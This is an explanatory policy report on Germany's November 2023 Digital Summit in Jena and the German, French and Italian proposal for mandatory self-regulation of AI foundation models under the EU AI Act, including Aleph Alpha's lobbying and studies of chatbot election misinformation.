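# Germany's 2023 Digital Summit in Jena and the push for lighter EU rules on AI models

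## The EU's AI law in autumn 2023 and the proposal by Germany, France and Italy

The German government held its Digital Summit, a yearly conference on digital policy, in Jena on 20 and 21 November 2023. Ministers there stressed the promise of artificial intelligence. Two days before the summit opened, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Those rules were among the last big open questions in the EU's planned AI Act, which negotiators in Brussels hoped to finish on 6 December. For a few weeks, it seemed the dispute could stop the whole law from passing.

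### A law about uses, and a model without a fixed one

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, basing duties on the risk of each use. The proposal banned a few applications, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and left most AI largely alone, according to *Byte by byte*, the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's critical history of lobbying over the law. Software that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk because employment is one of the sensitive fields, along with education, law enforcement, migration and several others. A spam filter that uses a similar statistical technique would face almost no requirements.

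A model with no fixed purpose fits badly into this scheme. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* points out that the Commission's draft in effect exempted developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models from several requirements. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The same model could write a poem, sift CVs or answer a medical question, and its developer could not list in advance what people would do with it.

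The Council, which represents the member states' governments, responded by extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the difficult details for the Commission to settle later. In the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members in charge of the bill, suggested in March 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT should count as high-risk. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would catch many activities that carry no risk, and Parliament moved away from the idea.

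In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a new Article 28b, which applied only to foundation models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) quotes the definition of a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data at scale, is designed for general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Anyone supplying such a model would have to show the authorities how they had dealt with its reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Suppliers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

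Article 28b did not make foundation models high-risk by default, but its duties applied to the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it. This was a departure from the 2021 design. Sarah Chander of the association European Digital Rights thought Parliament's text covered the models only to a limited extent, but a Stanford University study, also cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that existing providers largely fell short of it. They scored especially low on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

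### The October tiers and the November walkout

Once Parliament and Council each have a version of a law, small teams from both meet with the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on one text. These meetings are private, so most of what outsiders know about the autumn 2023 talks comes from leaks and freedom-of-information requests. Between the political rounds, staff work on the wording in "technical" trilogues. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, at that time Spain, negotiates for all 27 governments and needs a mandate from them.

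To pass, the AI law needed the support of at least 15 EU governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, which is called a qualified majority. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have close to half, so they needed only one more government to block the AI law.

In October the negotiators were discussing sorting foundation models into tiers. All providers would have to show that they respected EU copyright law and let rights holders opt out. The top tier would cover "very capable" models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Their providers would face regular external vetting and checks by independent auditors, and would need a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers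 would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

The tiered proposal would also have created a category for general-purpose systems "at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the negotiators to reject this category. It also complained of overlapping obligations and poorly defined concepts, and doubted that thresholds from such a young field of research were the best proxies for risk. That last doubt is reasonable, but it applies to any tiered scheme, and Google had an obvious interest in the outcome.

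An agreement on tiers seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan, which the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain model obligations, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to the model. "High-impact" models would also have to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

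Three days later the talks broke down, though accounts of the date differ slightly. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early on 9 November, at a Council working party where governments spoke against any rules for foundation models. That appears to merge two events, since Parliament does not take part in the Council's internal working parties. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a report published by a Berlin news service on Monday 13 November, placed the walkout at the technical trilogue on Friday 10 November. It reported that Parliament's representatives left together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who was among those who left, also gave the day as Friday. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under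 pressure*, he recalled that he had put the law's chances that day at between zero and 10 percent.

France and Germany led the resistance at this stage, and Italy joined them in the joint paper eight days later. On 15 November, members of the German parliament's digital committee asked the government what it wanted. Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, replied that the government wanted to separate the use of models from their development. According to the minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she added that development should be subject to transparency rules and a duty to supply some general information, and that the government and the European Parliament agreed such rules were needed. Germany's position before the paper was therefore less absolute than "no regulation of models", as critics often described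 it.

### What the paper proposed

The governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* on Saturday 18 November 2023. It is a non-paper, the Brussels term for a position paper without official standing, and is a couple of pages long. It opens with support for the AI Act in general and for Spain's search for a compromise.

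The three governments argued that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". On that basis, they distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems. A foundation model is the trained network that a developer such as OpenAI produces, while a general-purpose system is a product built on it for users, such as a chatbot. The governments thought rules for general-purpose systems fit the law's risk-based approach, because they saw the dangers in how AI is applied. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted to build, in the meantime, on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

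They named two starting points for these codes. One was the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had just agreed on principles for developers of advanced AI. The other was Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which covered voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk class.

The proposal would require developers to publish a model card, or information sheet, for each foundation model. The card would have to contain the information a reader needs to understand how the model functions, what it can do and where its limits lie. As examples from existing industry practice, the governments listed the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network, a rough measure of its size), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find security weaknesses. The "best practices within the developers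 community" would shape the content, so the companies would have a large say in what counted as a good card.

An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* took this to mean a European body, which is the natural reading, although the paper doesn't say at what level the body would operate. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations, which would be the only pressure on developers at the start.

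The proposal put off sanctions until after an observation period, whose length the governments did not fix. If, after that, developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements, others reported the breaches, and the developers still failed to correct them, a sanction system "could then be set up". It would first require an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment, and probably a second round of legislation. The sanctions would have covered only transparency, so a developer who published an honest model card about a dangerous model would not have faced them.

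In the paper, the governments also opposed a two-tier approach for foundation models, without giving a reason. This is odd, because if only about ten providers fell into the top tier, most of them American, the tiers would have spared most European developers. In an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin research centre KIRA, recommended strict rules for only the strongest models. He argued that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe. The governments may have objected because a European company that caught up with the leaders would end up in the strict tier itself.

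### How mandatory was it?

The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is ambiguous. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explained it as a set of voluntary rules that would bind companies that signed up. The joint paper's own wording suggests otherwise. It states that defining model cards and making them available for each foundation model "constitutes the mandatory element", and it contains no exemption for developers who decline to sign.

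The text gives no legal basis for the obligation to publish a model card. If the AI Act was to require the card, the governments were proposing a minimal statutory duty, with companies writing the standard themselves. Christmann's remarks in the Bundestag committee suggest that the German government had something like this in mind. If the duty rested only on the codes of conduct, it is hard to see who could have forced an unwilling company to publish.

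Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and saw the proposal as a declaration of lofty principles that nobody outside would check. That is somewhat too harsh, since the proposal mentions a governance body and possible later sanctions. But it uses only the word "could" for both, and the objection holds for the whole observation period. The lawyer Philipp Hacker made a more practical point on 7 December, in a press briefing that Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023) transcribes. He said that a company that tires of self-regulation can simply leave, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter, and that regulators then have no way to hold it to its commitments.

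The law needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, and the paper changed few minds in Parliament. On Monday 20 November, the first day in Jena, the Spanish presidency said that it appreciated the contribution and would keep seeking an agreement. The members following the bill for Parliament's political groups cancelled their meeting that day. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) of 21 November reported that Parliament rejected the proposal, and predicted that statutory rules for foundation models would now lack a qualified majority in the Council.

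### The German follow-up: let standards bodies do it

Within a week, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, was promoting a variation. Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023) reported on 26 November that he had proposed having standards bodies regulate AI models. By then, some people involved in the talks were saying openly that the law might have to wait for the Belgian presidency in 2024.

The idea came from the last paragraph of the joint paper, where the governments praised European standards for being able to adapt to future developments. For decades, EU legislators have written general requirements for products, and the Commission has asked the European standards organisations for the technical specifications. A manufacturer who follows the resulting standard can presume that the product meets the law. A committee can revise a standard more easily than Parliament and Council can amend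 a regulation, which matters for a technology that changes every few months.

This reasoning has a gap, however. A standard of this kind adds detail to a legal requirement, but the three governments did not yet want to write detailed requirements for models. Without a legal requirement, the standard would be as voluntary as a code.

Critics also worried about who writes the standards for the AI Act. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, said that industry was writing most of them. Only two civil society organisations took part, as observers without a vote. An anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that the work takes hours every week, that large technology companies can pay for it while most NGOs cannot, and that consultants need not disclose their clients. This is one person's testimony,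 but it agrees with Wachter's account.

### The objections, and the governments' reply

On 26 November the NGO Atomium wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety, as Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*. An appeal by AI4People of the same date, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), went further and accused the three governments of representing non-European interests. It listed the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, among those who wanted rules for foundation models. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that if the law dropped foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted by Bareis).

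The small firms' position makes sense because the joint paper would place binding duties on whoever turned a model into a system, often a smaller company that had bought access to somebody else's model. Such a company cannot inspect or repair the training data. Wachter compared this to making every household install a filter when a mountain spring is contaminated with lead, instead of cleaning the spring. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued on technical grounds that bias in the training data persists whatever a product developer does, and that nobody can test a model's cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability by examining only the finished system.

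Germany's data protection authorities, which would have to deal with the consequences, also opposed the proposal. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 30 November that the joint conference of federal and state supervisors objected to removing foundation models from the law and leaving them to self-regulation, partly because the legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. The three governments had said their aim was "legal certainty, clarity and predictability". Earlier that year, the federal commissioner for data protection (BfDI) had argued for considering foundation models separately so that lawmakers could regulate their development and release without leaving gaps along the value chain.

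The three governments expected codes and model cards to ensure that information passed along the value chain, so that a company buying a model would know its limits. That is enough for some risks. A hospital that learns from the card that nobody tested the model on medical questions can decide not to use it. But a card only requires the developer to inform buyers, not to fix the model, so it does not help where every available model has the same flaw or where the developer has not looked for the flaw.

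Their stronger argument was that it was too early for detailed rules. Parliament had written Article 28b within months of ChatGPT's release, when developers were still working out how to test the technology, and a regulation that fixes methods or thresholds too early may soon measure the wrong thing. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, has Franziska Brantner, state secretary in the economics ministry, describing the technological and legal terrain as not yet defined. In lecture slides from December, the law professor Schwartmann (2023) listed the same worry among the arguments for self-regulation, noting that nobody could foresee the consequences of Parliament's rules and that strict ones might hold European companies back in international competition.

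The argument against untested norms is stronger for some duties than for others. Red-teaming was hardly untested, since the governments themselves had listed it among existing industry practices. Much of the disagreement was about who checks the results and what happens when they are bad, and the EU had plenty of experience with both questions from regulating other products.

The case for lighter rules also rested on competition. Reinhard Brandl, speaking for the opposition CDU/CSU in the Bundestag committee, said that 73 percent of large models came from the United States and 15 percent from China, and called producing more of them in Europe a question of sovereignty. Hacker doubted that rules for models would hinder this. Hacker cited a new study by the Future Society that put the cost of developing a high-end model at about €60 million and the cost of complying with Parliament's proposal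 at about 1 percent of that, or roughly €600,000. Hacker thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the leading German and French developers, could manage this. The governments' paper contained no estimate, but the Future Society favoured regulation, and its figure leaves out liability and delay, which many companies feared more than paperwork.

By the end of November the drafts were moving towards a middle position. Fortune (2023) reported on 27 November that the Commission had a compromise text that avoided the term "foundation model" but obliged makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. A Spanish proposal of 28 November, as Hacker described it, kept two levels of duties. All models would need transparency about training data and a copyright procedure, and high-impact models would also need risk management, red-teaming and cybersecurity.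 The threshold for the higher level was 10^26 computing operations in training. Hacker wanted 10^24, because the most advanced models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably have fallen below 10^26 and avoided the stricter duties.

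## What ministers, companies and critics said at the Jena summit

The Jena conference was the sixteenth in a series that the German government began in 2006 as the National IT Summit. According to *Digital-Gipfel als Aufbruchssignal für die digitale Zeitenwende* (2023), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, earlier summits led to 115, the single phone number for public offices, and Gaia-X, a European cloud and data infrastructure project. The hosts in 2023 were the economics ministry under Robert Habeck of the Greens and the ministry for digital affairs and transport under Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP. Their motto was "Digital transformation at a turning point. Sustainable. Resilient. Future-Oriented."

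Eight ministries took part, and the economics ministry (BMWK) counted over 1,000 experts from the digital sector. The main programme in the Volkshaus, a conference hall, was closed to the public. Residents could visit a free side programme at five other places in the city, which drew about 2,000 people, according to the City of Jena's *Putting the city in the shop window* (2023).

### The programme and its speakers

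The ministries named AI as one focus of the two-day summit, but only seven of the roughly 45 entries in the printed programme mention it in the title (de.digital, *Programm Digital-Gipfel 2023*, 2023). Others covered digital identity, farm data, the energy use of computing, building plans for railways and volunteering in rural areas. The AI sessions were mostly about applying the technology, for instance in early warning of climate disasters, in factories and offices, or in public administration.

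Only one session description mentions the AI Act, that of a panel on AI and ethics on the morning of Tuesday 21 November, straight after the ministers' keynotes in the largest hall. Habeck joined four guests on the panel. Vanessa Cann ran nyonic, a start-up developing foundation models, and Nicole Büttner ran Merantix Momentum, another AI start-up. The other two guests came from civil society: Carla Hustedt of Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, and Matthias Spielkamp, co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems.

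On Monday, Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI Association, moderated a smaller session on whether generative AI was the future of the German economy. The speakers were an official from Habeck's ministry, the chair of the German Ethics Council, a Bosch manager and a researcher from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. On Tuesday afternoon Chancellor Olaf Scholz closed the summit in conversation with Büttner and Ralf Wintergerst, the president of Bitkom.

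The programme lists no speaker from Aleph Alpha, the German company with the most at stake in the dispute over foundation models. Its staff may well have been among the thousand participants, but the summit's public record contains no statement by the company. SAP and Siemens sent speakers to sessions on cloud infrastructure, data sharing and women in technology. Daniel Privitera, who wanted strict rules for the strongest models, was on a panel about disinformation.

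### The ministers' case

Habeck made his best-known remark of those days in an interview with Wintergerst for Bitkom's podcast, not in Jena. He warned that too much regulation could leave Europe with "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road", according to a report by the news agency dpa in Qatar Tribune (2023). Bitkom (2023) had announced the episode as available on Friday 17 November, the day before the three governments circulated their paper. The agency carried the remark on Monday 20 November, and a fuller version of its report, Aussiedlerbote's *Digital summit*, could give the impression that Habeck was speaking at the summit's opening.

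The traffic comparison is awkward for someone who wants to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. Road law covers how people drive, but a manufacturer also needs official approval for a type of car before selling it, regardless of who will drive it. The comparison does support moderation, since overly heavy rules can deter people from driving at all. In the same interview, Habeck said that Germany also had to "trigger a real wave" of venture capital, which suggests he did not think regulation was the only obstacle to AI development.

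Wissing and Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, had also spoken to Reuters before the summit. According to Inquirer, Wissing said that lawmakers should regulate only the uses of AI if Germany was to compete in "the top AI league". Brantner described the joint proposal as a balance between using AI's opportunities and limiting its risks. The programme listed Brantner in four sessions on Monday, on energy, industrial data, cloud infrastructure and digital sovereignty.

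In Jena, Wissing called the agreement with France and Italy a "great success" and said Europe should not signal "that we want to become the most strictly regulated market". If it did so, he argued, the technology would move away and other parts of the world would develop it under completely different or lower standards. The broadcaster n-tv reported these remarks. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation* reproduces them but does not make clear whether they come from the keynote or the press conference. He wanted the rules to distinguish between AI in critical infrastructure, AI in services such as telephone hotlines, and uses that the law should ban, such as certain kinds of facial recognition.

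This argument is incomplete, because the AI Act was to apply to anyone who sold an AI system in the EU, wherever they had developed it. A company that moved to California would still have to follow the rules for its European customers. Moving would help only a company that gave up the European market or released its products there later. That can happen, and investors may also prefer a place where a young company can experiment with less paperwork. But if the fear is that Europeans will use models built to lower standards, binding rules for every model on the European market are one way to prevent that.

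### Habeck against Spielkamp

The sharpest exchange came on the Tuesday panel, where Spielkamp spoke first and described a study of how chatbots had answered questions about the October elections in Hesse and Bavaria. Spielkamp said the systems "spit out a lot of nonsense". Spielkamp also said that companies had developed models that could do serious damage and had already put them on the market, and that the self-regulation the German government proposed was not an adequate answer. This account comes from a dpa report, which is also available in translation as Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*.

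Habeck defended the distinction between the basic technology and its applications. Anything can be misused, the minister said. "We can use electricity to kill people and build electric chairs", but electricity also runs medical equipment and makes education more accessible. Habeck added that Europe had to have a technology before committing it to European values, and that regulation should not restrict Europeans so much that "only Elon Musk remains". Musk had founded the AI company xAI that July and just presented its chatbot, Grok.

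Hustedt said Europe must not follow the Chinese or the American path just because it was afraid of being left behind. The government's own programme gave this objection some support, because the panel's description included the question of how "ethical digitalisation" could become a competitive advantage. According to DW's *3 ways Germany wants to claim tech leadership* (2023), a reporter's account from Jena, officials hoped that strict standards would give German AI an edge with customers who cared about privacy. That hope is hard to reconcile with the belief that strict standards drive developers away, unless one can say which standards attract customers and which only add costs, and nobody on the panel is on record as having done so.

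In *Nicht an den Faltenbalg lehnen!*, a newsletter from that week, one eyewitness, Andreas Streim, called the debate a clear win on points for Habeck. Habeck had skipped the usual prepared statement to argue with AlgorithmWatch directly, and he told the critics that treating AI as an application instead of a technology was intellectually questionable. Streim thought the other side had probably not expected such a direct exchange. He was also a press spokesman for Bitkom, which backed the three governments' proposal in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) two days after the panel, so his verdict comes from one side of the argument. His account does confirm that Habeck took on the objection openly.

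The joke about Musk has a serious point. A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a billionaire's, so rules can help the firms that are already ahead. Whether they do depends on the law's thresholds, and the tiers under discussion in Brussels would have put the heaviest duties on the largest models. Musk is also an odd choice for defending voluntary codes, given the Twitter example Hacker gave at the Science Media Center briefing.

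### Is a model like electricity?

The electricity comparison works well for deliberate misuse. A power company cannot know whether its current will run a ventilator or an electric chair, and it cannot alter the current to allow one and prevent the other. It makes more sense to regulate the device and the person who uses it. Schwartmann makes the same argument in lecture slides with the example of a hammer, whose maker is not responsible when somebody uses it for murder. Much of what people fear from language models is deliberate misuse. A model that can write a polite reminder can also write a fraudulent one, and its developer often cannot tell them apart.

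In Spielkamp's example, however, voters ask an ordinary question in good faith and get a false answer, with no misuse involved. The example came from a study that AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co* presented before the elections. The study tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which combined OpenAI's model GPT-4 with a search engine. Asked on 12 September for recent polls in Bavaria, Bing Chat put the Free Voters party at 4 percent, when the actual polls had it between 12 and 17. It never named all the parties' leading candidates in Hesse correctly, and repeatedly gave the conservative candidate as Volker Bouffier, who had already retired from politics. Asked about a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet from the schooldays of the Free Voters' leader, Hubert Aiwanger, it invented a leaflet about Covid vaccinations.

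AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published the full results in December, after the summit, as *Generative AI and elections* (2023). Between 21 August and 2 October, the researchers used automated browsers to ask Bing Chat about the elections in Hesse, Bavaria and Switzerland, and collected 5,759 question-and-answer pairs. A third of the answers contained factual errors, and in 40 percent of cases the chatbot avoided the question. Some false answers cited a news outlet that had reported the matter correctly. The error rate did not fall as the elections approached and more information appeared online. After Microsoft promised improvements, the researchers took another sample a month later and found little change.

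Electricity has no counterpart to this, because current carries no information about election candidates that could be right from one power station and wrong from another. But electricity can be faulty at the source, through surges or an unstable frequency, and the grid is subject to binding technical rules because a fault there reaches every appliance on the line. Taken seriously, Habeck's comparison suggests rules for both the appliance and the supply.

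Still, the Bing Chat study does not settle the matter in Spielkamp's favour. Bing Chat was an application, and the three governments' paper would have treated it as a general-purpose AI system, which the law could regulate. Habeck could have replied that Microsoft should answer for the product it sold. The study also could not separate GPT-4's errors from those caused by the way Microsoft had connected it to the search engine. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics argued that the language models themselves are at fault, because they put words together by probability and not by truth, and that the errors therefore carry over into every field where companies use such models. That is plausible, but their experiment covered only one product and one subject.

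In a later investigation, before further state elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch again found wrong answers from chatbots and asked the companies about them. Google replied that the researchers had reached its Gemini model through the interface for software developers, and that in its own tests the consumer version blocked election questions as intended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*. If Google was right, the safeguard was in the consumer app, not in the model. A regulator who looked only at the app would find little wrong, but a small company that built its own service on the model would get the wrong answers without the safeguard and would have to notice the problem before it could fix it.

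Chatbots were still giving American users false information about voting before the midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one study of seven chatbots, 13.9 percent of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, adds that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. ChatGPT was wrong one time in ten and Claude one time in three. The questions differ too much from those of 2023 to measure progress, but the wide spread between chatbots means that providers' choices affect accuracy.

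The best remaining argument for Habeck's side is that nobody can build a faultless model. Schwartmann's slides include a version of this argument, that no training method can rule out every violation of somebody's rights. This is a good reason not to make developers guarantee perfect results, but a weaker reason to excuse them from looking for errors and reducing the ones they find, which is closer to what the European Parliament had asked for. The same slides list discriminatory output among the risks of the models, because a model can reproduce opinions common in its training data without any user wanting it to.

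### Money, staff and speed

Büttner told DW that start-ups were not against regulation as such, but that "we have to let the technology develop and grow first", and that if Europe overregulated now, the technology would not develop there at all. Büttner also said that both start-ups and medium-sized companies had real trouble finding people. Bitkom had counted a shortage of 137,000 IT specialists at the end of 2022, and Wintergerst said at the summit's press conference that the shortage had since worsened.

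The extracts that Bitkom (2023) released from Wintergerst's speech on Tuesday hardly mention regulation. The Bitkom president said that "Germany's greatest risk is the risk of the missed chance". He said German research was among the best in the world, but companies too rarely turned it into products, and AI had to get out of the universities and into the market. Bitkom's own survey suggested that businesses were partly to blame. Some 87 percent of companies considered digital technology decisive for competitiveness, yet fewer than one in three planned to invest more in it, and a lighter AI Act would do little to change that.

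In his closing conversation, Chancellor Scholz said "We need to accelerate our efforts" and praised Germany's new immigration law for skilled workers as the most modern in the world. DW's report of the talk doesn't mention foundation models. According to Bitkom, Wissing was satisfied with the government's speed and said it would reach the goals of its digital strategy within the parliamentary term if it kept up that pace. This seems optimistic, since the government had completed only 13 percent of its 334 digital projects halfway through the term, according to Bitkom's count from the opening day.

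### What the speakers meant by sovereignty

In the ministries' press release, Habeck called for more "technological and digital sovereignty". Few at the summit would have disagreed, partly because the term meant so many things. It was "one of the defining buzzwords of our time", according to one session's description, and another session was meant to clarify what the goal was.

For some speakers, digital sovereignty meant making critical goods at home. Wintergerst praised the chip factories planned in Magdeburg, Dresden and Ensdorf as a basis for it, and said on the opening day that they would make Europe harder to blackmail. On this view, a factory's location matters more than its owner. The American company Intel was to build the plant in Magdeburg, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was leading one of the projects in Dresden. A TSMC manager sat on Monday's English-language panel about sovereignty,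 next to the head of Microsoft Germany, a Kenyan minister and a Brazilian state secretary.

The cloud computing session, with speakers from SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Siemens and Bosch, was about a European alternative to foreign suppliers. Sovereignty in this sense depends a good deal on ownership and control, so a Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt would not be enough. Other sessions used the word on a smaller scale. In a project for sharing cultural data, it meant that a museum or theatre could offer its data on its own terms. In labour minister Hubertus Heil's session on AI at work, the aim was for employees to use the technology "souverän", which in everyday German means with confidence and competence.

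Two of these meanings of sovereignty support different positions in the dispute over foundation models. When Habeck said that Europe first had to have the technology, he was treating sovereignty as the ability to make it. Wissing explained this view more fully after the summit, in another Bitkom podcast on 1 December. He said Germany had to master AI and not only import it, and recalled how supply chains for medicines had failed during the pandemic (extracts in Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing*, 2023). On this view, even good rules have a drawback if they slow down the few European developers.

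Hustedt's warning against copying China or America fits better with sovereignty as control, the power to decide on what terms a technology enters one's own society. A binding rule that OpenAI must follow to sell in Germany adds to that power, whether or not a German competitor exists. The rule would not secure the supply if an American company or government cut Europe off. A German developer would help with that, but it would not make the imported models that most Germans were using more reliable.

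## How Aleph Alpha and the trade associations lobbied the German government

Aleph Alpha had no speaker on the Jena programme, but its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had been meeting ministers since the summer. Andrulis, a former Apple manager, started the company in Heidelberg in 2019. It developed the Luminous family of large language models and sold them to businesses and public authorities. Andrulis claimed in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, a written statement for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023, that no other company in Europe offered base models of comparable size.

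### A national hope and its half a billion dollars

The economics ministry wanted a company like Aleph Alpha. In April 2023 its officials briefed two state secretaries for a video conference with German firms about large AI models. BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), the briefing paper, warned that Germany and Europe could fall behind and come to depend on American models. German firms would then have to share sensitive business data with foreign suppliers and would find it hard to switch, and people trained in Germany might leave. The paper listed Aleph Alpha's Luminous and the image generator Stable Diffusion, from LMU Munich, as relatively successful German models. It put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at 10 billion dollars and Aleph Alpha's venture capital at €28 million.

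That €28 million came from two funding rounds in 2021, of €5.3 million and €23 million, according to Tech.eu's database entry *Aleph Alpha*. On 6 November 2023, two weeks before the summit, Aleph Alpha announced a new round of more than $500 million. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and Ipai, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn. The Decoder's *Aleph Alpha raises more than $500 million in Series B financing round* also lists SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and an investment arm of the Burda media group as investors. The round seemed to be what the ministry's officials had hoped for. In April they had written that catching up would need heavy investment from business, and had advised the state secretaries not to bring up public money.

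Most of Aleph Alpha's $500 million package was research funding rather than investment in the usual sense. The company later put the total at €470 million, made up of €110 million in equity, €300 million in research funding and €60 million in order commitments, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024). Equity is money that investors pay for shares, and the company can spend it as it likes. An order commitment is a promise to buy, so the company still has to deliver something in return. The research funding was for a new subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research, and the company said it came without conditions.

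The business magazine Capital examined Aleph Alpha's financing round in 2024, in an article available in English as Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background* (2024). It cited an unpublished annual report that showed about €108 million in the company's account at the end of 2023, revenue below €1 million and a loss of about €18.9 million. A presentation for investors had asked for only $100 million. Early in 2024, Andrulis had insisted to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the money would be paid in full and that nobody had artificially inflated the sum. When Capital asked about the gap, a spokesperson pointed to earlier press reports, including a November 2023 Financial Times report that only a quarter of the money was equity. The breakdown was therefore already public, although the round remained known for the "half a billion" figure.

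In the debate about regulation, the headline figure of half a billion dollars supported Aleph Alpha's argument that it was a credible European rival to OpenAI and worth protecting. But it weakened Andrulis's main argument from May, that the company could not afford to document its models.

### Andrulis's case to the Bundestag

The Bundestag's digital committee held its hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, when Article 28b, the European Parliament's rules for foundation models, was still a draft. The committee asked how Germany could avoid complete dependence on foreign models. Andrulis answered that Aleph Alpha had about a thousandth of OpenAI's capital and that the planned regulation made it harder to catch up.

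His first reason was that the drafts kept changing and were full of undefined legal terms. Standards bodies and supervisors would have to fill the gaps, and the European Court of Justice would settle what the rules meant only years later. He also said customers were already raising the future requirements in contract negotiations, which cost the company money before any law existed. Investors were becoming more cautious, he said, and experts who should have been looking for new business models were spending their time on regulation.

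The complaint about uncertainty is convincing, but it also counts against the alternative Volker Wissing promoted in November, leaving AI models to standards bodies. Andrulis had named those bodies as one cause of the delay. A company that wants to know its duties soon may be better off with a short, clear statutory list than with a code or standard that somebody still has to write.

Andrulis asked how a small or medium-sized company was supposed to show, under Article 28b, that it had dealt with risks ranging from health to the rule of law. He argued that it would need to have or hire specialists in each field, at a cost nobody could predict. He made similar objections to the requirements to write extensive technical documentation, summarise copyrighted training data and have independent experts help evaluate the model. He wrote that rich companies from outside Europe could meet all these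 requirements with armies of lawyers, so it was no surprise that they were calling for strict regulation.

The Future Society later estimated that complying with Parliament's rules would cost about €600,000 for a model that took €60 million to develop. For Aleph Alpha, that would have been about 2 percent of the €28 million it had raised by May and roughly half a percent of its equity from the November round, but more than half of a year's revenue, which was less than €1 million. Aleph Alpha could not have paid to develop such a model in May, so its own compliance costs might have been lower. At a press briefing in January 2024, an academic said that compliance costs were no problem for start-ups building top models but could be a hurdle for small firms (Science Media Center, 2024). Aleph Alpha aimed to build top models but had the revenue of a small firm.

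Andrulis did want some rules. He wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk fields needed to know about the AI provider's methods and to be able to inspect and control the environment in which the software ran. They could not be expected to use the technology responsibly, he argued, if they could not see how results came about or run essential functions reliably on their own infrastructure. These demands were sensible, and they also matched what Aleph Alpha advertised, which was explainable AI that customers could keep under their own control. Such a rule would have been harder on OpenAI, which offered its models as a remote service. Andrulis wanted the AI law to leave out data protection, copyright and climate policy.

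### Twelve meetings and a cabinet retreat

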